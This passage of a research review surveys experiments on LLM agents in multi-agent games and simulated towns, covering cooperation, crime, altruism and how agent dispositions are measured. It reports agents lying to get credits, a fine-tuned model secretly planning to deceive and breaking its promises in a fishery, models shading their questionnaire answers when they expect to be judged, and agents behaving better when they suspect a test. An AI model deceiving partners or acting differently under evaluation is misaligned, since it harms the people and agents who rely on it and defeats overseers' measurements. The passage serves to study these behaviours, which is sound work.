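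Even if the difference is real, a fixed rule of hitting back only when attacked could explain it without any drift. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the all-Claude world, so an agent following that rule would have behaved just as Kade did in both worlds. A player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma follows a similar rule when it defects only after its partner has. If Kade had been drifting towards the arsonist's norms, we would expect it to start harming agents that had done nothing to it, but it never did.

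The change in the Grok agents is much larger. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the influence of a majority that mostly followed the rules. Elsewhere they write that the Claude pair lived among a "high-violation majority" in the same world. The first description is closer to their own figures, since Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in their breakdown by agent. (That total is well below the 352 crimes in the news reports, so all these counts are best treated as rough.)

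But the Grok agents in the mixed world also had only three of the ten roles, and some roles made conflict more likely. The conflict mediator, Anchor, had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" and to use physical confrontations. Grok played Anchor in its own world, where Anchor was in the first fight, but Gemini played Anchor in the mixed world. Some of Grok's improvement may therefore come from having less confrontational roles.

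The models still behaved differently when they lived in the same town. Gemini agents broke rules about a hundred times as often as Claude agents. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with the claim that no model is cooperative on its own.

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report the same overall pattern each time, but their detailed figures come from one run per world. They present the comparisons as illustrations and make no statistical claims about the models. They also chose inexpensive models over each company's best. They work for Emergence AI, the company behind the platform, which Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction* describes as one of the company's products. Emergence AI stands to gain if developers conclude that short tests of single models are not enough and that they should test agents in mixed groups. However, it has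 released its prompts and logs, so others can check the analysis.

### Restraint, inactivity and lies

A low crime count can mean that agents held back or that they did very little. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but they also cast no votes and failed to do what they needed to stay alive. Their low total mostly reflects how few actions they took before they died, since per action they broke rules about as often as the Grok agents in the mixed world.

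In the mixed world, crimes rose quickly and then leveled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the population may have developed some restraint, but Desmarais reports that crimes leveled off once seven of the ten agents had died. Those deaths would reduce crime whatever the survivors had learned.

The Claude agents were busy for the full 15 days, so their clean record does look like restraint. But they were not especially honest. Akkil and colleagues used another model to flag possible lies in every world, then checked the flagged statements against the town's records. They confirmed 18 lies in the Claude world, more than in any other. Typically, an agent that still had credits to spend told several others that it had none left and would shut down unless they sent it one. These agents lied but did not use force, whereas Berg and Lulla's steered model exploited people without lying to them.

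In the mixed world, the researchers confirmed no lies by the two Claude agents. This is weak evidence that the group made them more honest, because the statements flagged in the Claude world came from only about six episodes among ten agents. At that rate, two agents would account for about one episode on average, so finding none is unsurprising.

### A guard and a prisoner

An agent's role in a group may affect its behaviour as much as the other members do. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simulated prison inspired by the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. One agent played a guard who had to keep order, and the other played a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or help to escape. The guard's persona was abusive, respectful or left blank, and the prisoner's was rebellious, peaceful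 or left blank.

Six models produced 2,400 conversations of 19 messages each. Two of the models often mixed up their assigned roles (for example, a guard might ask to be let out), so the researchers based their main analysis on the 1,600 conversations from the other four.

The guard's persona affected hostility more than anything else did, according to *I Want to Break Free!* (2026), an article from FBK, the Italian research institute where several of the researchers work. Compared with a guard with no assigned persona, an abusive one raised the share of toxic messages in a conversation by about 25 percentage points, and a respectful one lowered it by about 12. An abusive guard also cut the prisoner's chances of getting what it wanted by 91%. The prisoner's goal barely affected hostility, but a request for yard time was 35 times as likely to succeed as an attempt to escape.

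Some conversations turned hostile even when both personas were blank. Campedelli concludes that roles and hierarchy can be enough to cause antisocial conduct. That may be right, but every conversation included a guard and a prisoner. Without a comparison between equals, or between a manager and an employee, the experiment cannot separate the effect of hierarchy from that of a prison setting. The setting could itself cause hostility, because models were probably trained on many violent stories about prisons.

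One result counts against a simple version of the group view. If agents become hostile because their partners are, hostility in one agent's message should help predict hostility in the other's reply. Campedelli and colleagues tested for this in both directions and found no such pattern, although each agent spoke only nine or ten times, which is little data for this kind of test. Still, the higher toxicity in conversations with an abusive guard could come from the guard's own insults, without the other agent becoming more hostile.

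### Two types of model in one city

In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) found two types of model, one selfish and one altruistic. They argue that the difference is built into the models, which is nearly the opposite of the view that behaviour depends on the group.

In their simulation, 225 agents live in a city of nine neighborhoods, each with room for 50. A resident is happiest, with a score of 1, when its neighborhood is exactly half full. Below that point the score is twice the density, and above it the score is 1.5 minus the density. A resident therefore scores higher in a neighborhood slightly over half full than in one slightly under, which creates a social dilemma.

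Suppose one neighborhood has 30 residents, who score 0.9 each, and another has 20, who score 0.8 each. A resident who moves from the emptier neighborhood to the fuller one raises its own score from 0.8 to 0.88 but lowers the city's total by 1.28. A resident who moves the other way lowers its own score from 0.9 to 0.84 but raises the total by 1.32. The best outcome for everyone is 25 residents in each neighborhood.

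The researchers ran the simulation with and without a message board where agents could post anonymously and like each other's posts. In the table, welfare is the city's final total as a share of the best possible total, and unselfish moves are those that raised the total without benefiting the agent that moved.

| Model | Welfare, no board | Welfare, with board | Unselfish moves, no board | Unselfish moves, with board |
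|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 86% | 93% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 94% | 0% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 100% | 31.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53.8% | 63.6% |

Li and colleagues call the first three models "Adaptive Egoists" and the last three "Altruistic Optimizers". They repeated the experiment with three prompts. The first did not mention that other residents were also making decisions, the second did, and the third also told agents to consider how their moves would affect everyone else's. Under all three prompts, with and without the board, only the last three models reached the best possible outcome. If behaviour depended only on circumstances, at least one of these changes would probably have made the two groups harder to tell apart.

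The individual models were less stable than the two categories. With the third prompt and no message board, o1-mini reached 94% of the best outcome, about as much as it did with the board and the second prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, may not belong among the egoists, because its moves seem more incompetent than selfish. Without the board, it made no moves that benefited itself at the city's expense, but between a third and about three fifths of its moves, depending on the prompt, left both itself and the city worse off.

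"Altruistic" is also a strong word for what the other models did. In the example above, the agent that makes the unselfish move loses 0.06, and the other residents gain 1.38 in total. Under the earlier formula, an agent with a w of only about 0.05 would make that move. The experiment can separate agents that care slightly about others from agents that do not care at all, but it does not show how much the agents that care would sacrifice.

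The more serious limitation, for the group view, is that every city contained copies of a single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro made sacrifices among agents that made them too. Nobody knows whether it would have continued if its neighbors had been o3-mini agents that moved into every space it gave up. Li and colleagues varied the instructions and the means of communication, but not the company. Their results are good evidence that some differences between models survive a change of prompt, and weak evidence about a change of neighbors. (Measuring how much of an agent's conduct is due to its partner requires giving the same agent many different partners.)

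The message board provides some evidence that the group influences at least some models. The most popular post among the o1-mini agents, with 1,981 likes, urged everyone to keep the neighborhoods balanced by staying put. With the board, the o1-mini agents made fewer selfish moves and more unselfish ones. The o3-mini agents also made fewer selfish moves, but still made no unselfish ones.

### Copies that act together

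Copies of one model can behave alike in ways that people in a group do not. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which such agents made the same choice even when they had countless alternatives. When 30 agents began a programming project at the same time, 18 of them each created a separate version of the code and gave it the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which badly lowered their scores.

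Agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it, and the text they have read. When all three are the same or similar, agents tend to make the same decisions, including the same mistakes. People in the same situation differ in temperament, experience and attention, so they rarely all defect in the same round, and those who keep cooperating give the others a reason to resume. If copies of an agent all defect at once, each sees only defection, and a group playing an unforgiving strategy such as GRIM would never cooperate again.

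Suppose ten agents share a resource that collapses if four or more of them overuse it in the same month, and each agent overuses it one month in ten. If they decide independently, four or more will overuse it in about 1.3% of months. If they are copies that always decide alike, all ten will overuse it in 10% of months. The average amount of overuse is the same in both cases, so testing one agent at a time would not reveal the difference.

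Something similar happened when Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that checked the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This didn't require any agent to wish the others harm.

Acting alike can also help agents cooperate. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, many models cooperated when told that their partner makes decisions as they do. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. It still expects them to be more alike than people are when many of them face the same situation.

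This gives another possible explanation for the five towns' results. If ten copies of Grok all tend to hit back when hit, one fight can spread through the group. Three Grok agents living with seven others have fewer neighbours who will hit back, so violence would be lower in a mixed town even if no agent had adopted another's norms.

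## Whether a disposition can be measured and holds from one partner to the next

One game shows only how one agent treated one partner. If the agent cheated, it may cheat everyone, its partner may be an agent that everyone cheats, or the two may cooperate unusually badly with each other. The character view and the group view disagree about which of these explanations is most common, and deciding between them requires a way to measure an agent's disposition.

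Researchers have three main ways to measure an agent's disposition. They can ask the agent about itself, have it divide points between itself and a stranger, or have it play with many partners. These methods often give conflicting results.

### Questionnaires

A questionnaire is the easiest test to give, but people distort their answers when something depends on the result, and language models do too. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a test called TRAIT, which has about 1,000 everyday situations for each dark-triad trait. Each situation has four possible responses, two typical of a person high in the trait and two of a person low in it. The score is the share of high-trait responses the model chooses.

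The baseline prompt promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Other prompts gave the model a reason to look good, by saying that it was applying to work at a psychological treatment center or that a court would use its answers to decide whether it was ready to return to society. Two more gave it a reason to look bad, by saying that it was applying to lead a restructuring that would hurt employees or that signs of impairment could get it treatment instead of prison. None of these prompts told the model how to answer.

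Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism when they had a reason to look good, especially in the job application. Most scored higher when they had a reason to look bad, though less consistently. Psychopathy scores started close to zero for most models and changed less predictably. When the researchers told the models outright to come across as ruthless in the job application, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points.

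That last result is unsurprising, since the models were following instructions. The changes without instructions matter more, because every real test has some context that a model can pick up on. But these changes don't prove that the models were hiding anything. A model that reads about a job at a treatment center may answer as the kind of person who would apply for it. Some of the differences may also come from the wording, since the researchers used only one version for each situation.

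Questionnaire scores also do not reliably predict conduct. In the experiments described earlier, Lulla and colleagues' training changed both scores and conduct, Berg and Lulla's label-based steering changed only scores, and Hsing and colleagues' training changed mainly conduct.

### Allocation tasks

An allocation task replaces questions about character with choices that have a price. The standard one for social value orientation, by the psychologist Ryan Murphy and colleagues, has six items. Each offers nine ways to divide points between oneself and another person, who has no say and cannot respond. The score is an angle:

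SVO = arctan [(average points for the other − 50) / (average points for oneself − 50)]

Murphy and colleagues divide the scores into four bands.

| Angle | Orientation |
|---|---|
| Above 57.15° | Altruistic |
| 22.45° to 57.15° | Cooperative |
| −12.04° to 22.45° | Individualistic |
| Below −12.04° | Competitive |

This example uses an agent that values the other's points as much as its own (w = 1 in the earlier formula) and prefers an even split when the totals are nearly the same. In each pair below, the agent's own points come first.

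| Item | Options range from | To | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100, 50) | (50, 100) | (75, 75) |
| 2 | (85, 15) | (100, 50) | (100, 50) |
| 3 | (50, 100) | (85, 85) | (85, 85) |
| 4 | (50, 100) | (85, 15) | (50, 100) |
| 5 | (85, 85) | (85, 15) | (85, 85) |
| 6 | (100, 50) | (85, 85) | (85, 85) |

Both averages are 80, so the ratio is 30/30 and the angle is 45°, well inside the cooperative band. An indifferent agent (w = 0) averages 92.5 points for itself and scores between −7.8° and 7.8°, depending on its choice in item 5, where every option gives it the same points.

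The task measures spite much less precisely. An agent with w = −1 scores −16.3°, but an agent with w = −1/2 can make the same six choices. The difference matters because repeated play can restrain only the less spiteful agent.

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, used the task with eight models, both as a measurement and as an instruction. They compared the results with how the models and a sample of people played the centipede game. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to take three quarters of a pot, which ends the game and leaves the rest to the other player. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. If both players pass until the end, they get nothing in one version and split the pot evenly in the other. Selfish players who reason backwards from the last turn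 take the money immediately.

The task was a poor measure of disposition. On average, a model's angle had no detectable relation to how it played the centipede game. The angle also changed with details that should not matter. Listing the nine options in reverse order tended to lower the scores, and GPT-5.4 came out as self-interested when it chose for itself but as prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose.

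It worked much better as an instruction. The researchers took 56 sets of answers from the human sample, told the models that these were their own earlier choices, and gave them the resulting angle and its label. Models with a higher assigned angle were generally less likely to take the money. The gap between the models' play and people's shrank by an average of 25% in the version that ends with nothing and 36% in the version that ends with an even split.

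This shows that models understand what a prosocial person would do, which is different from being prosocial. The prompt told them to act in line with the profile, so the profile worked much like a persona. The models also matched people less well than the improvement suggests. In the version that ends with nothing, flipping a coin at every turn came closer to human play than six of the eight models did, even after conditioning. In the other version, the closest match came from GPT-5.4 Mini, which usually failed a test on the rules.

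### Separating the agent from the partner

Questionnaires and allocation tasks reveal little about whether an agent behaves the same way with different partners, because the other person is absent or a stranger. The remaining method is to have each agent play with many partners and tabulate the results. The cooperation rates below are invented.

| | Honest partner | Erratic partner | Cheating partner | Average |
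|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| **Agent B** | 90% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| **Agent C** | 45% | 40% | 35% | 40% |
| **Average** | 75% | 60% | 45% | 60% |

A test with only the honest partner would make A and B look identical. The full table shows that A cooperates with nearly every partner, while B mostly treats each partner as that partner treats it. C is uncooperative with every partner.

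Psychologists analyze such tables with the social relations model, which David Kenny and colleagues developed to study how people perceive and treat one another. It splits each entry into four parts:

cooperation rate = overall average + agent effect + partner effect + pairing effect

The agent effect is the agent's average minus the overall average, which gives +20 points for A, 0 for B and −20 for C. The partner effect is the column's average minus the overall average, which gives +15 for the honest partner, 0 for the erratic one and −15 for the cheat. The pairing effect is the difference between how often an agent cooperates with a particular partner and the rate expected from adding both effects to the overall average. For B with the cheat, the expected rate is 60 + 0 − 15 = 45%. The actual rate is 30%, so their pairing effect is −15.

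Squaring the effects and adding them up shows how much of the variation each kind of effect accounts for. In this table, agents account for 54%, partners for 30% and pairings for 16%. In their strongest forms, the character view predicts that agents account for nearly all the variation, and the group view predicts that they account for hardly any. The shares depend on which agents and partners are tested, so a researcher who tests very similar partners will find small partner effects. Each pair also has to play several times, or chance will look like a pairing effect.

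### Sixteen personas against each other

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) built a table of this kind with 16 personas from the Myers-Briggs typology, which sorts people along four either-or dimensions, such as introvert or extrovert. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, played every persona against itself and every other persona. Each pair played ten 20-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

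Whether a persona was "Thinking" or "Feeling" affected cooperation far more than the other dimensions did. Feeling personas, who put harmony and other people first, cooperated 76% of the time, compared with 22% for Thinking personas, who put logic first. Introverts cooperated only about 6 percentage points more often than extroverts. Thinking personas earned slightly more than Feeling personas, 45.5 points per match compared with 41.2.

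Most of this looks like an agent effect. When Qiu hid the record of earlier rounds, average cooperation stayed at 49%, so the agents had hardly been reacting to what their partners did. The gap between Feeling and Thinking personas also remained when the prompt left out the partner's type. But partner effects appeared when agents had no persona and knew only their partner's type. They cooperated more with partners labeled Feeling, although the label did not change the payoffs. With no personas or labels, cooperation fell to 7%.

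For a small model, a persona prompt that describes someone as strategic and unsentimental is practically an instruction on how to play, so the large agent effect may reflect the prompts more than lasting dispositions. Two other small models also cooperated more as Feeling types, but the size of the gap varied. With Google's Gemma 3, Feeling types cooperated 58% of the time, compared with 2% for the other types, and earned slightly more because they cooperated so reliably with each other.

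Qiu also placed 50 of these agents in networks where each played only its neighbors. If agents cooperate 49% of the time regardless of partner, both sides of a random pair should cooperate in about 24% of rounds (0.49 × 0.49). Mutual cooperation was almost exactly that when agents knew only their own history with each neighbor. When they also learned what share of their neighbors had cooperated in the last round, it rose to between 37% and 48%, depending on the shape of the network. A table of pairs would not have predicted this rise, which supports the group view. Cooperation also depended on which personas had the most connections. In one type of network, it was 67.5% when the best-connected tenth of the agents had a sociable Feeling persona and 28% when they had a commanding Thinking persona.

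### Responding to partners without responding well

Averages can hide the rule an agent follows. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, try to infer the rule from an agent's moves. They train a program on simulated games between players with known strategies, then use it to classify how language models play. The strategies include always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) and win-stay-lose-shift (repeating a move after a good result and switching after a bad one). Identifying the rule also requires varied partners, because a tit-for-tat player, an unconditional cooperator and a win-stay-lose-shift player that starts by cooperating all make the same moves against someone who never defects.

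*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five commercial models adjust to their partners and to the stakes. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability p. If the players reach the target by contributing equally, each keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so reaching the target leaves them better off only if p is above 1/2.

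When all six players were copies of one model, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and contributing achieved nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna could usually say which strategy paid more at a given risk, but their contributions barely changed with the risk. Asking an agent for the best move may therefore be a poor way to predict what it will do.

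The researchers then had each model play with five simple programs. When the programs never contributed, the group could not reach the target, so the best response was to contribute nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 8 units, mostly before their partners' behavior was clear. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 gave about 30, including more than 11 after the target had become impossible to reach.

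These models did respond to their partners, despite the title of the work. When each partner gave a fixed 0, 2 or 4, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, and the level of risk explained almost none. For a player who always made the most profitable choice, risk would have explained half of the variation. The models often adapted in ways that did not benefit them. These partners differed as much as the rules allow, so differences between ordinary partners would probably explain less of the variation.

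### Distrust aimed at people

These experiments don't show whether an agent treats partners differently because of what they do or what they are. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) separated the two by showing models the same record of behavior and changing only who or what it belonged to.

They first gave models different expectations of people. Another model wrote four sets of about 12,000 documents each, including news articles, research papers and forum threads. All four sets describe the same everyday uses of AI assistants, such as a researcher asking for help with a literature review, and differ only in why people want the help. In the prosocial set, most users want to benefit others. In the antisocial set, most want to exploit others. In the third set, they want to advance their own legitimate goals, and in the fourth, they just want to get the task done. The researchers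 fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-32B on each set.

The models then played a slightly different trust game from the earlier one. The model starts with $10 and decides how much to send. The amount sent is tripled, and the recipient may send some of it back. In some versions, the model saw ten earlier exchanges in which the recipient had returned either a generous share or very little. The table shows the average amount sent.

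| Recipient and record | Original model | Prosocial training | Antisocial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, generous record | $6.21 | $8.60 | $7.26 |
| User of AI assistants, generous record | $5.99 | $8.60 | $3.66 |
| Random device, generous record | $5.13 | $8.90 | $8.98 |
| Person, exploitative record | $3.93 | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative record | $3.64 | $5.40 | $7.19 |

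The antisocial model sent almost nothing to a person who had exploited others, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. Greed can't explain the difference, because the device had returned just as little, and the money it kept still went to another participant. Low expectations don't fully explain the model's distrust either. Both trained models predicted that an AI user with a generous record would return about $15 if sent the full $10, yet the antisocial model sent less than half as much as the prosocial one. It seems to have learned a reluctance to give certain people the chance to take advantage of it.

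The bottom two rows show how misleading an average over partners can be. The prosocial model sent $4.22 more than the antisocial one to the person and $1.79 less to the device. In the social relations model, each agent effect is about $0.60 in size, while each pairing effect is about $1.50. No single value of w for the antisocial model would predict both of its choices.

For unfamiliar recipients, too, a questionnaire score alone would have given the wrong prediction. On a scale from 1 to 5, the antisocial model's trust in people was 1.67, compared with 4.00 for the original model, but it sent an unknown person $3.47, more than twice the original's $1.54. It sent $3.01 to an unknown user of AI assistants and $5.29 to an unknown AI agent. The prosocial model sent more than the antisocial one to people and AI users, but the difference was smaller for AI agents.

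Some of the play is hard to interpret as trust. The original model sent more to a known exploiter than to a stranger. The prosocial model sent nothing after seeing three exploitative exchanges and $4.30 after seeing ten. Small differences in these games probably mean little, but the gap between $0.08 and $7.19 is too big to dismiss.

The antisocial model's suspicion also extended to ordinary requests. It attributed bad intentions to the user in 78% of harmless requests, while the other models did so in at most 2%. For requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, the rate was 99%, and it was the same whether the user's five previous requests had been considerate or exploitative. This suspicion is a problem for cooperation because good behavior does not reduce it. Yet this model was also the most willing to help with malicious requests.

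### One retrained agent in the fishery

Kumar and colleagues also put their models in the GovSim fishery and told each agent to maximize its own long-term income. They first gave all the models some extra training in tool use, because the fine-tuned ones often produced answers that the simulation could not read.

| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| Five original | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
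| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

In the first month, the antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average while everyone else took 10. In every run, its private notes from that month included a plan to mislead the others. When it promised to keep to a limit, it broke that promise the next month 82% of the time. In one run, it took 30 tons, agreed to a limit of 10, and then privately decided to take 12 because it expected the excess to pass for a mistake. It apologized, did the same again, and in the fourth month took half of what was left.

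This is sociopathic conduct by the earlier definition, but it was also a poor strategy. If the agent caught what it planned to in that run, it finished with about 69 tons, whereas steady restraint would have brought it 120. A competent ruthless agent would have kept fish in the lake at least until the last month. The groups of five prosocial agents did worse than the original model, so the fine-tuning seems to have damaged the models' ability to manage the lake. But that damage can't explain the contrast between one prosocial and one antisocial agent, since both had the same kind of training.

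It is less clear why reading about bad people made a model behave badly. The antisocial model may have expected exploitation and exploited others first, or it may have taken on the character of the people it read about. Its dark-triad scores support the second explanation, since it chose the psychopathic response in 96% of situations, compared with 2% for the original model. The researchers ruled out a simpler explanation, that the documents had taught the model to imitate a bad AI, because a version trained without descriptions of how the assistant behaved still destroyed every fishery it joined. A model trained on texts about misaligned AI did less harm. Five of its 15 groups lasted the year, and it hardly ever planned to deceive.

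The second model the researchers tested, OLMo-3.1-32B, differed in several ways:

- Antisocial training lowered the amount it sent to strangers below the original model's, from $2.30 to $1.10, so its behavior matched its low score on the trust questionnaire.
- The antisocial version again sent more to an exploitative device ($3.50) than to an exploitative person ($1.50). But the prosocial version sent the device $6.50, so the antisocial one was no longer the more generous of the two towards devices.
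- The original OLMo was a poor fisher, and only 3 of 5 groups lasted the year. With one prosocial agent, 7 of 15 did, and with one antisocial agent, none did.
- All 15 groups of five prosocial OLMo agents collapsed.

The damage done by a single antisocial agent and the preference for devices over people with the same bad record appeared in both models. The sizes of these effects differed, and the benefits of prosocial training appeared in only one model.

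### The case against toy games

Most of the evidence so far comes from simple games, and some researchers doubt that such games reveal much about an agent's character. Cecilia Tilli gives four reasons for this doubt in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*.

A game with two moves and known payoffs leaves out most of what an agent would meet in a real negotiation. In a more realistic game, though, it becomes hard to tell a cooperative agent from one that is just good at reasoning.

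Another objection is that a model's choices can depend on framing that has nothing to do with the payoffs, and models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma. Saponara and colleagues found effects of option order and prompt type, which supports this objection. Neutral action labels like those in CoopEval reduce the problem, though a model may still recognize the payoffs.

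Tilli also argues that current agents pursue goals only weakly, so they may seem cooperative only because they fail to notice that defecting would benefit them. This could give false reassurance about later agents that do notice. The contributions at zero risk are a good example, because they fell sharply once Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4. But the same result weakens the objection for these models, because they pursued a goal well enough in that simple case once they were given one. Nearly all the models in CoopEval likewise defected when told to maximize their own points.

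The last reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. A model that behaves better when it notices a test will look safer than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent cheats 40% of the time in real work but only 2% of the time when it suspects a test, and that it recognizes 90% of tests. Its measured rate of cheating is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

A second agent that cheats 20% of the time in real work but never recognizes a test would score 20%, so it would appear to cheat more than three times as often as the first agent when it really cheats half as often. Evaluation awareness can therefore distort comparisons between agents as well as individual scores. A simulation of five agents fishing in an imaginary lake looks nothing like the work that companies give to language models, so a capable model may easily guess that it is being tested.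 The questionnaire results also suggest that expecting to be assessed affects how models respond, since many gave more considerate answers when a prompt said that an employer or a court would assess them.

### Testing one property at a time

Tilli proposes measuring the separate properties that cooperation depends on, instead of judging agents by whether they cooperate in a simulated dilemma. Researchers would study how a property affects what happens between agents, and measure how much of it a given agent has. For the first task, Tilli points to Piatti and colleagues' finding that fisheries lasted longer when agents considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

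A workshop of researchers drew up most of the list of properties, which fall into five clusters:

- **Motives**, such as altruism, spite, patience and impartiality between partners.
- **Understanding of itself and others**, including how well the agent judges whom to trust and what it assumes about strangers.
- **Communication and commitment**, such as keeping promises at a cost, making threats and deceiving.
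- **Norms**, such as noticing a group's rules, following them and punishing those who break them.
- **Strategic ability**, including how consistently the agent pursues goals and how easily others can exploit it.

Several of these properties have already appeared here as numbers. Altruism and spite correspond to w and patience to δ, while a lack of impartiality would show up as pairing effects. Testing the properties separately lets a researcher measure each one with many different tasks, so that no single framing decides the result. Short, ordinary-looking tasks are also harder for an agent to recognize as tests than a simulated fishery is.

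Tilli acknowledges that the properties overlap, that an agent may show one in some groups but not in others, and that much of researchers' earlier work may become useless if they define an important property badly or overlook it. Tilli would therefore still use simulations to check whether agents with known properties behave together as predicted.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent may have an ability and not use it. GPT-5.6 Luna would have scored well on a test of whether it can tell which strategy has the higher payoff, but that score would have been of little use in predicting how much it contributed. Propensities are no easier to isolate. In a test of generosity using devices, the antisocial Qwen model would have looked more generous than the prosocial one. Researchers who divide cooperation into properties still need to test each one with many kinds of partner, including kinds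 that the agent may have learned to distrust. The strongest justification for the approach would be evidence that separately measured properties predict how a new group of agents will behave, and Tilli gives no example of this.

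## Whether more capable models cooperate less

Better reasoning could make an agent more or less cooperative, depending on the situation. An agent that understands the consequences has a selfish reason to limit its catch in a fishery that has to last a year, but also to defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The first well-known results, from a fishery scenario, suggested that stronger models cooperate better.

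### Stronger models in the fishery

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues ran GovSim with fifteen models, five times in each of its three settings. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most of the smaller models did not keep it going that long in any run.

The researchers also gave each model separate tests of the skills it needed. In one, the model had to work out how much it could safely take while guessing what the others would do. Scores on this test accounted for 82% of the variation between models in how long the resource lasted. This suggests that models cooperate more when they understand the situation better, but more capable models do better on all such tests, so the correlation cannot show which skill mattered. Even the best models depended on talking to each other, and when they chose a catch alone, they picked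 a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the work with three runs per model and confirmed that large models could sustain the fishery while small ones failed without help. It also mixed the strong model DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and found that DeepSeek-V3 could lead GPT-4o-mini to behave more sustainably.

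Among newer models, survival tracks size less closely. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests a version of the fishery in which each agent starves if it cannot meet its need for seven units of fish a round. Everyone survived in all five of GPT-5.4 Mini's runs, three of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. But everyone also survived in three of Mistral Small 4's runs and in none of the larger Mistral Large 3's. Mistral Large 3's agents showed restraint, never taking more than the lake could replace, but they starved anyway, apparently because some of them caught too little.

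### Reasoning models that keep their money

The first evidence that more capable models cooperate less came from models trained to reason at length before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested GPT-4o, which has no such training, in a one-off public goods game. Four players each have 100 points and either keep them or put them into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of its own 100 points.

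GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its cooperation fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it contributed only 33% of the time. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again had a similar effect. The reflection result is weaker evidence, because almost any change from 96% would be a decrease, and asking the model to think again may have just made it less sure of its first answer.

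Li and Shirado then compared pairs of models from four developers, with 100 trials per game.

| Models (without and with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with | Public goods, without | Public goods, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
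| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 already defected nearly always in the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning, and Claude's behavior barely changed. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it switches reasoning on and off in one model, whereas GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their training.

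OpenAI's o1 also spent points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else less often than GPT-4o did, in 59% of trials compared with 98%. For DeepSeek and Claude, the effect of reasoning on punishment depended on the game.

The models played ten rounds in groups of four. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. But groups made up entirely of o1 earned an average total of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups made up entirely of GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave less the longer it played with o1, while o1 gave somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation ended below 50%.

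### Free-riding when punishment is available

People often restore cooperation in a public goods game by punishing those who don't contribute. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models the same opportunity. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds without talking, and the prompt gave them no goal. In each round, an agent chose one of two groups and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. Members of one group also received 20 tokens for rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent this way could either give another member one token or take three away.

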